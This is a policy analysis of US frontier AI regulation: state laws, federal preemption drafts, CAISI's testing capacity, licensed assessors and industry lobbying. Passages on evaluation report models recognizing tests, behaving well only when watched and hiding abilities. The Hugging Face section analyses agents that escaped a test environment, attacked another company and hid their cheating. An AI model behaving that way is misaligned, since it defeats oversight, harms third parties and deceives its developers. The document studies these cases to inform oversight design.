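The best-known estimates of what differing state laws cost companies concern privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that fifty separate state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. This was a projection, since only three states had passed comprehensive privacy laws at the time. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general had estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion to start complying with that state's privacy law. They assumed a cost of $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500.

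We can learn little about frontier developers from either figure, because a privacy law can apply to any company with a customer database, whereas SB 53 covers only a handful of companies. There seems to be no published estimate of the three frontier laws' combined cost, or of how much of that cost comes from the differences between them.

Those differences matter more than the number of laws. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year complying with its first frontier law, and each additional state copies most of that law, so the developer can reuse 90 percent of the work. Each new state then adds $500,000:

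| States with a frontier law | Yearly cost if 90 percent of the work carries over | Yearly cost if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $15 million |
| 50 | $29.5 million | $250 million |

A single federal law that cost $5 million to follow and replaced the three state laws would save this company $1 million a year in the first case and $10 million in the second. The $250 million in the bottom row is only half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that has just passed $500 million.

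The three current laws are much closer to the first case. None of them seems to require anything that another forbids. Apart from urgent cases, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, but it still has to check three definitions of an incident and send reports to three sets of officials. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois also make large developers keep ownership and business information on file with the state, while California does not. These differences add real work, but much of it is paperwork.

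Companies have more reason to worry about future state rules than current ones. New York's new office can write its own rules, and other states don't have to keep copying California. A state could require a test that another state considers too dangerous to run, or make developers publish details that another state lets them redact for security.

Supporters of preemption often say that state legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined that claim in 2025 and found that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He also noted that roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. If those shares applied evenly, 1,000 bills would produce about 12 laws with specific requirements for AI developers, and most of those would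 probably not be about frontier models.

In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Governors signed only two frontier laws that year, in California and New York. The other measures cover subjects such as deepfakes and government use of AI. Some of them may well be expensive for small companies. That is an argument for displacing those particular laws, but the federal frontier bills would leave many of them in place.

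### Three clauses and three laws

A preemption clause can look narrower or broader in a summary than it is in practice. The clearest way to see each clause's effect is to apply it to three California laws: SB 53, the training data law AB 2013, and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and has special protections for minors.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from adopting, keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment," according to DLA Piper. The ban would therefore have applied to a state law only if the law regulated what happened before a model's release.

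That line is hard to draw. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March and retrains it in April after learning that it encourages self-harm. The April training comes after the first version's release but before the second's. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, similarly notes that developers keep changing frontier models after deployment.

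Some of SB 53's duties concern the development of models and others do not. A framework for testing unreleased models is clearly about development. A report that someone used a released model in an attack is not, so a literal reading might have left California's incident reports partly in place. The sponsors evidently did not intend this, since *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists SB 53 as a law to "federalize" and AB 2013 as one to preempt. California would have lost its own rule in both cases, but Congress would have replaced SB 53 with a similar duty, while putting nothing comparable in place of AB 2013 for most developers.

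Trahan's office explained dropping AB 2013 by saying that the law applies to developers of any size, including start-ups and people who share open-source models. That is a fair criticism, but it does not explain why Congress should also stop a state from writing a better law that covers only large companies.

SB 243 would mostly have survived the June clause because it regulates chatbots already in use. But the Future of Privacy Forum warned that a chatbot law would be less certain to survive if it required changes to how a developer trains or tests its model. The draft also preserved general laws and product liability claims, so a family could still have sued over a defectively designed chatbot even if the defect came from its training.

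Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a court would ask whether the state law deals with one of three functions (disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting) rather than when something happened. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the text "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies."

AB 2013 would probably survive that test, and so would SB 243's protections for minors. SB 53 would lose its main publishing and reporting duties, unless a court decided that a ban on "new" obligations does not apply to older laws.

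The bill text from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also has an odd result for incident reports. It limits the disclosure and audit functions to catastrophic risk, but its description of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model. Suppose a state required chatbot developers to tell its health department whenever a suicide filter failed. The bill's exception for minors would protect that law when the user was a child, but a developer could argue that Congress had displaced it for adult users. A court might reject the argument because the heading refers to "frontier AI," but clearer wording would avoid the lawsuit.

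Read literally, the July clause might block milder state laws while allowing some stricter ones. It covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, which are the milder ways to regulate a developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have banned dangerous releases and required a way to shut models down, and neither duty fits those three functions. Under that reading, California could not ask for a safety report but might be able to ban the release. It could not require a license for catastrophic risk, however, because the audit function covers certifications and approvals. A developer could still argue that a ban conflicted with the federal system as a whole, but it would be relying on a judge's inference rather than the bill's text.

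The November texts, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, set a federal minimum that states can exceed. All three California laws should survive, because a developer can obey both them and the federal law.

A federal minimum standard, or floor, needs careful drafting too. Federal health privacy rules, for instance, leave state laws in place if they are "more stringent," which works when two laws restrict the same thing. It is harder to say whether a more detailed report due to California within 15 days is stricter than a less detailed one due to the federal government within 72 hours. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting states add any duty that does not make it impossible to comply with the federal one.

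| | June draft: no state laws on development | July bill: no new state duties in three functions | November texts: federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier safety) | Mostly displaced; reports on incidents after release are arguable | Publishing and reporting duties displaced, unless "new" spares older laws; whistleblower rules probably survive | Survives |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives | Survives |
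| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Mostly survives; rules on training would be arguable | Protections for minors survive; reports on adult users could be arguable | Survives |
| How long it lasts | Three years | No end date | Not a limit on stricter state laws |

DLA Piper notes that the June draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with its preemption of state law. If Congress had not acted by then, the state laws could have come back into force, returning developers to their current situation. That would have given both sides a reason to negotiate a permanent law.

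### The ceiling or the floor

Dean Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a model statute for Congress, makes one of the more careful arguments for limited preemption. Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, separates how companies build a model from how people use it. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so when states set different rules for training and release, they burden everyone, especially start-ups and open-source projects. People use the model in particular places, where states already regulate doctors, employers and landlords.

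He also thinks detailed rules about development are premature while the technology is new. Courts can adapt the ordinary duty of reasonable care as cases arise, while a statute written for this year's models may not suit next year's. His bill would therefore keep tort law and general state laws. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. In return, for three years, states could not put new duties on how developers build and release models in certain subject areas.

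The July bill appears to take some of its language from Ball's proposal. Both prohibit "new substantive obligations" on developers in a "Covered Subject Area," and their lists of protected state powers are similar. The word "new" makes more sense in Ball's version, which creates a temporary "learning period" when states would hold off on further rules. The House sponsors kept the word but removed the time limit.

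Ball's subject areas are algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health, which are also quite different from those in the July bill. His clause could therefore stop a state from telling developers how to train a chatbot to respond to suicidal teenagers, whereas the July bill would let a state do so. Ball's clause does not mention outside audits, so a state might still have been able to require audits like those in Illinois. The plan is narrow because it expires and leaves regulation of the use of AI to the states, but it covers some of the harms that legislators most want to address.

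Ball's distinction is a sensible starting point, and it exposes a weakness in a federal floor. Suppose Congress decided that developers should not need permission before a release. If one large state then required permission, every developer that wanted to sell there would need it, and would probably hold back the model everywhere until it was granted. A floor therefore lets the strictest large state set the national rule. In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a supporter of the July bill praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard," which a floor cannot guarantee.

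Some arguments for federal law do not require a ceiling. In an op-ed that DLA Piper quoted, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." A federal floor would address that concern as well as a ceiling would, because people in every state would get at least the federal minimum.

The main argument for a floor is that the federal government may do its job badly. A president could appoint an under secretary who approved every weak framework and investigated nobody. Under a ceiling, California could do little except sue under the federal standard, which the under secretary would have written. Defending the June draft, Trahan's office replied that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so that the federal government was not "a single point of failure." Shared enforcement would help if federal officials failed to enforce a good rule, but not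 if the rule itself were too weak or out of date.

AI rules can go out of date quickly. Within a year of SB 53 becoming law, its definition of an incident may have been too narrow to cover the losses of control at OpenAI. California can amend the definition, but if Congress had written it into a permanent federal ceiling on state rules, every state would have had to wait for Congress to change it.

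Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner. Some critics would accept a limited form of preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, advised Congress not to pass the June draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." When the sponsors narrowed the clause in July, the institute's Charlie Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he still saw flaws, according to Capitol Releases.

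Congress could make a federal floor less burdensome without taking away the states' power to act. It could create one form and one website for incident reports and require states to accept them, while letting a state ask for more information when it had a reason. SB 53 already lets California do something like this. Congress could also reserve a few decisions for itself, such as whether a model needs approval before release, and let states go further on the rest. These steps would remove much of the duplicated paperwork and prevent the worst conflicts. They seem to fit the evidence better than a general ceiling, because the frontier laws duplicate each other far more than they conflict.

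### Evidence that would help

From January 2027, large developers that have been following one state's frontier law will have to follow three. That is a good opportunity to measure the cost of each additional law. Developers could record the staff hours, legal fees and release delays that each one causes. They have an incentive to report high figures, so an outside body should check their records. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the market for independent assessors. Congress could ask the same office to examine compliance costs without waiting for a federal frontier law.

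If the second and third state laws turned out to add very little to developers' costs, the cost argument for displacing them would be weak. It would be much stronger if a developer had to run contradictory tests, or withheld a model from one state because of that state's rules. A threat to withhold a model would be much weaker evidence, since companies often make such threats while a bill is pending.

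The benefits of the states' extra rules are harder to measure. From 2028, audits in Illinois may find broken safety commitments that the disclosures required by California missed. New York may learn within 72 hours of incidents that would otherwise have stayed private. If the extra rules kept producing information that led companies to fix dangerous models, that would favor a federal floor. Congress could replace the state reports with little loss of safety if they were duplicates that nobody read.

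A ceiling would also limit what anyone could learn from state rules. If the June draft had become law in the summer of 2026, its three-year freeze would have blocked most of the New York and Illinois rules before they took effect. Congress would then have had to decide in 2029 whether to extend the freeze without knowing how those rules worked in practice.

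## Can the government judge a model and stop its release?

The latest federal proposals would leave stricter state laws alone and let officials block a dangerous AI model. That power is useful only if officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They need access to models before release, enough skilled staff, reliable tests, and independence from both the companies and the White House. They also need a legal standard for how much danger is too much. As of December 2026, the government has fairly good access to the leading models but falls short on the other requirements.

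### How officials stopped two models in June

The clearest case of the federal government taking frontier models off the market is its June 12 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreign national in the world, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

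Lutnick and Anthropic described the danger differently. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safeguards. The company considered these workarounds minor and common to other models.

It is also unclear who judged the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks," but when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, however, reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model days before the order,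 but that its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos again in late June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that he lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. The government can evidently stop a model within a day, but it has not published an evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was right to stop Mythos and Fable.

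### CAISI's money, staff and record

By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The agreements also allow classified testing, which matters for weapons. But the agreements are voluntary, and no law requires companies or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings.

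CAISI is small, with up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because CAISI can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is about eight times the $10 million. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. The safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, but there is no public evidence of it.

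In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient." He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November, the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked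 to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

The public can no longer check the government's evaluations of AI models. CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI security, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). The reports had not resumed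 by early November. Some results should stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself help someone build one, but that does not justify withholding a summary of CAISI's methods and conclusions.

### Who should check the companies?

Having private firms do the checking is one way around CAISI's limits. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have each of the largest companies hire a licensed assessor, or IVO. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted a similar idea in California, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes," according to *What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Such firms could pay salaries that the government cannot and change their methods without waiting for an agency to write a rule.

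The weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the IVO that assesses it. If only about five developers are in the top tier, an IVO that loses one client loses a fifth of the possible market. The bill bars payment that depends on the result of an audit, but an assessor can still worry about being replaced after a bad report. Accounting has the same problem. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work, which gave it a strong reason to keep the client happy.

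The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which made polluting plants hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It also relied on inspectors being able to repeat the auditors' measurements, and there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk from AI.

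The FRONTIER Act contains some of the Gujarat reforms. The under secretary for AI security could order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. That gives IVOs a reason to report faults. But the bill lets developers choose their IVO and does not expressly stop them from switching after a critical report.

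Congress could have the largest developers pay into a common fund and let the under secretary assign a licensed IVO to each by lottery. The lottery would keep an official from sending the harshest assessor to a company the president disliked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. It says safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That overlooks government testing, although CAISI's silence about its tests makes the difference hard for the public to see.

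Officials could also do all the assessment themselves. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that because there are about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster than building a private industry from nothing, and more independent. Government testers don't rely on developers for business, and they can use classified information about weapons. But an understaffed office ends up depending on the companies anyway. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

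Assessors will need access to more than a model's answers. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send a model questions will miss faults that someone who can examine its weights and training records might find. Under the bill, IVOs could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, broader access than most outside testers have had.

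For now, the best combination seems to be assigned private assessors, with government testers repeating some of their work. Private firms can grow faster than CAISI, and CAISI could focus on classified weapons tests and on catching assessors who are too lenient.

### When benefits must outweigh risk

An independent assessor still needs to know what counts as safe enough. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The answer depends heavily on one number that nobody knows. The test still has some appeal, because no useful technology is free of risk and a rule that demanded certainty would ban every model.

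Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and could help someone cause a pandemic that did $5 trillion in damage.

| Estimated chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | Passes easily |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | Passes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $2 billion | Exactly even, so it fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | Fails |

Two honest experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 for an event that has never happened. One expert's estimate would lead to the model being approved by a margin of $1.95 billion, while the other's would lead to its being rejected by a margin of $3 billion.

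Testing cannot settle the disagreement. If a tester runs a task 3,000 times without a failure, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the tester would know only how often the model fails in the test. The chance of a pandemic also depends on how many people want to start one, whether they have a laboratory, and whether anyone would stop them.

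Most of the information behind the estimate would come from the developer, which would set the risk thresholds in its own framework and run many of the tests. The IVO would then judge the result using methods it had proposed in its license application. The under secretary would have to approve those methods but would not have to produce a separate estimate. If several licensed IVOs used different methods, a developer could hire the one whose methods tended to give the lowest estimates.

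The secretary of commerce would use a different standard for emergency orders. It requires an imminent catastrophic risk and does not mention benefits, so a model could pass its IVO's assessment because its benefits were enormous and still face an emergency order. The bill calls for a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not say how likely a disaster must be to count as material, so a cautious secretary might block a model over a 1 in 10,000 chance while a more relaxed one might ignore a 1 in 100 chance.

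Congress could reduce the guesswork by requiring particular safeguards whenever a model has a defined ability. For example, a model that gave a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous virus would need specified filters and protection for its weights. Officials would still have to set the threshold, but assessors can test for an ability far more easily than they can estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

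### What a passed test is worth

Even tests of a model's abilities are less settled than the bills imply. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that methods for cyber, chemical and biological risks are also unsettled. A mandatory test can still be useful while researchers improve it, but passing an immature test does not show very much.

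Models can also often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers have since reported that newer models often suspect they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and then cause harm in ordinary use.

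Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 90 of the 100 when they do not recognize it. If every safe model passes, 910 models pass in total, and only 10 of them, about 1 percent, are dangerous. Now suppose 80 of the 100 dangerous models recognize the test and behave well. The test then catches only 18 of the other 20, and 82 of the 982 models that pass, or about 8 percent, are dangerous. Since 10 percent of the models were dangerous to begin with, a model that passes is only slightly less likely to be dangerous than an untested one.

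A failed test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it may know it is being watched is a serious concern. Recognizing a test also affects the results less when the test measures ability, since the model would have to hide a skill deliberately, although some models have done this in experiments. Testers can make their tests look more like real work, examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed the test, and study records of what it did when its developer used it. They should also keep monitoring the model after release, because a license granted once, based on one set of tests, would put too much trust in a pass.

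The government may also run out of time to test a model before its release. In June, OpenAI proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI could test two models at once and five arrived in the same month, three might reach the public without a completed evaluation. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release when a model failed its tests, an approach modeled on aviation. A model that failed because of a faulty test could then be blocked or withdrawn too.

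### Computing power as a trigger

Whether a company must undergo any of this depends first on the computing threshold, which it can apply before it trains a model. The threshold's weakness is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 10^26. The FRONTIER Act covers models above 10^26, so the later model would fall just outside it despite having the same abilities.

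The threshold also misses other ways of making a model capable. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and the bill does not count the computing that went into the large model. A company can also get better results by running a model for longer on each problem, but the definition does not count computing used after training.

The July bill requires the under secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider gains in efficiency. Those gains are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, but the under secretary may only raise it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies and universities that officials could not extend their own powers. That concern is reasonable, but an administration friendly to the industry could raise the threshold to 10^27, and its successor might need an act of Congress to lower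 it again.

The secretary can issue emergency orders only against frontier models, so if officials found that a model below the computing threshold could design a virus, they would have no power under the act to stop it. They would have to improvise again with export controls or some other older law. Congress could fix this by letting the under secretary lower the threshold within a set limit, such as 10^25, after public comment. It could also let officials designate an individual model below the threshold when tests show that it has a listed dangerous ability. Officials could then stop that model, while routine checks would still depend on computing power.

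### The Hugging Face attack under the July bill

The bill's other main trigger is a critical safety incident. The table applies each part of that definition to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, assuming that the law had been fully in force and that the models were above the computing threshold.

| Part of the definition | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them | Apparently not, since the known losses were customer datasets |
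| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the known harm was far below the bill's thresholds |
| Loss of control of the model | Probably, because the agents left their test environment and attacked another company |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, since the agents tried to hide their cheating |

Deception counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior." OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so it would have trouble arguing that it had designed the evaluation to provoke deception. Loss of control is the stronger ground because it has no exception for tests. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. That argument would be weak if, as California alleges, the company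 did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. Khan cites cybersecurity law as a warning, since officials there still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress required reports.

OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report to the under secretary, starting when it had good reason to believe an incident had happened. If Hugging Face called at noon on a Monday, the report would have been due by noon on Thursday. State attorneys general who had signed up could also have received the report. The separate duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours would probably not have applied, because there was no sign of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

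The reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Hugging Face could have reported the incident itself, because the bill lets any member of the public do so confidentially. However, the under secretary must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The under secretary could not have subpoenaed OpenAI's records. But OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier, and the under secretary can order companies in that tier to undergo a new assessment after an incident. An IVO could then have demanded the logs. This would probably have been the most useful part of the law in July, since the public would otherwise have depended on OpenAI's own account and on a state lawsuit four months later.

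An emergency order is less certain. The attack fits two of the bill's descriptions of dangerous conduct: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The secretary would also have needed to find a material risk that one such incident would reach the bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. While the agents were still active, the secretary could have argued that they might attack a hospital next or tamper with software that thousands of businesses download from Hugging Face. That might have been enough for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment.

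But the attack would probably have been over by the time officials heard about it. An order would then have depended on evidence that OpenAI was about to run similar agents under the same weak controls. With such evidence, the secretary could have banned that kind of internal testing until OpenAI improved its isolation, without restricting ChatGPT. The corrective orders in the November text seem better suited to the case, because they could require OpenAI to fix its test environment without proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

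### Abuse and weakness

People who fear political abuse of a blocking power can cite the June order. The Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the Commerce Department was singling the company out, according to Just Security. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call." None of this proves that officials acted for political reasons, but a company that receives a secret letter has no good way to find out whether they did. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to individual companies.

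Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts." The FRONTIER Act would partly meet those conditions. It would allow a hearing and a lawsuit, and it would require the secretary to publish final orders, show the company the information behind a provisional order and answer any request to lift an order within 14 days. It would also bar the secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

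The bill has two gaps that would worry a company the president disliked. The secretary must include a technical assessment with a final order only if the department has published methods that bear on the danger, so a secretary could avoid the duty by publishing none. The bill also allows only an emergency order to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule might not have stopped Lutnick's June letter, which gave foreign military use as its reason.

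Others fear that officials will not use the power. An IVO must refer an imminent danger to the secretary, but the secretary does not have to act. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, and a secretary who blocks a popular model will quickly face complaints from its customers and investors. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason, according to Transformer. The move would bring CAISI closer to weapons experts, but those departments also answer to the president.

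Congress could require the Senate to confirm the under secretary, whom the July bill lets the commerce secretary appoint alone. But Congress probably could not protect that official from being fired, because the Supreme Court ended such protections for agency officials in June 2026. Publishing technical assessments may be a more reliable safeguard against abuse and neglect. Congress could require CAISI to write one whenever the secretary blocks a model or declines to act on an IVO's referral, and to publish it with only the dangerous details removed. A court could use the assessment to judge whether an order had a factual basis, and Congress could use it to see whether the secretary had ignored a warning.

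## Lobbying, campaign money and the 2026 election

Only Congress can give federal officials lasting power to block AI models, and many people are trying to influence its vote. State officials write to Congress to protect their own laws, companies hire lobbyists, and rival factions of the AI industry paid for advertisements in the 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won control of both chambers in those elections.

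### How officials lobby one another

State officials opposed preemption early and in large numbers. The table lists their main letters to Congress in 2025.

| Date | Who signed | What they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | 40 attorneys general from both parties | The ten-year moratorium |
| June 3 | 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states | The ten-year moratorium |
| June 27 | 17 Republican governors | The moratorium in the Senate's version |
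| November | 36 attorneys general from both parties | Preemption in the defense bill |
| November | About 280 state legislators from both parties | Preemption in the defense bill |

The signers disagreed on how to regulate AI. A conservative attorney general who wanted to keep children away from chatbots could sign the same letter as a liberal one who worried about biased hiring software, because preemption threatened both their laws. The signers were also defending their own powers. The letters are therefore better evidence of what state officials wanted than of which system would work best.

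The governors' letter, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, probably mattered most in 2025, because Republicans ran the Senate and the letter came from their own party. Four days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, though the collapse of the Cruz-Blackburn compromise also contributed.

In February 2026, by contrast, the White House sent Utah legislators a memo opposing HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The memo called the bill unfixable, and the bill did not become law. A Republican president has much more influence over legislators in Utah than over those in California or Illinois. That may be one reason all three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures.

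### What the companies spend and ask for

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, Google more than $10 million, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The smaller budgets grew fastest. For 2024, Nvidia had reported about $640,000 and Anthropic about $720,000.

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including taxes and trade, so nobody can tell from them how much it spent on a particular AI bill. They also leave out state lobbying and money for election campaigns.

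In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state AI rules. OpenAI suggested that companies could cooperate voluntarily with the government in return. That December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But Nvidia's most direct interest is in where it may sell its chips. It fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

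Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt and that Congress should pass a federal transparency standard instead. But the reaction to Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill showed that the company does not always take the stricter side.

Trade groups often make the more detailed objections. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, generally supported the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, Roll Call reported. If NetChoice got its changes, companies would still benefit from preemption but would accept lighter obligations in return.

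### Two rival campaign networks

The industry also tries to influence who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rule that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*,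 2026).

Public First, which started a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. It also has one committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines," according to a public radio report (WYSU, 2026).

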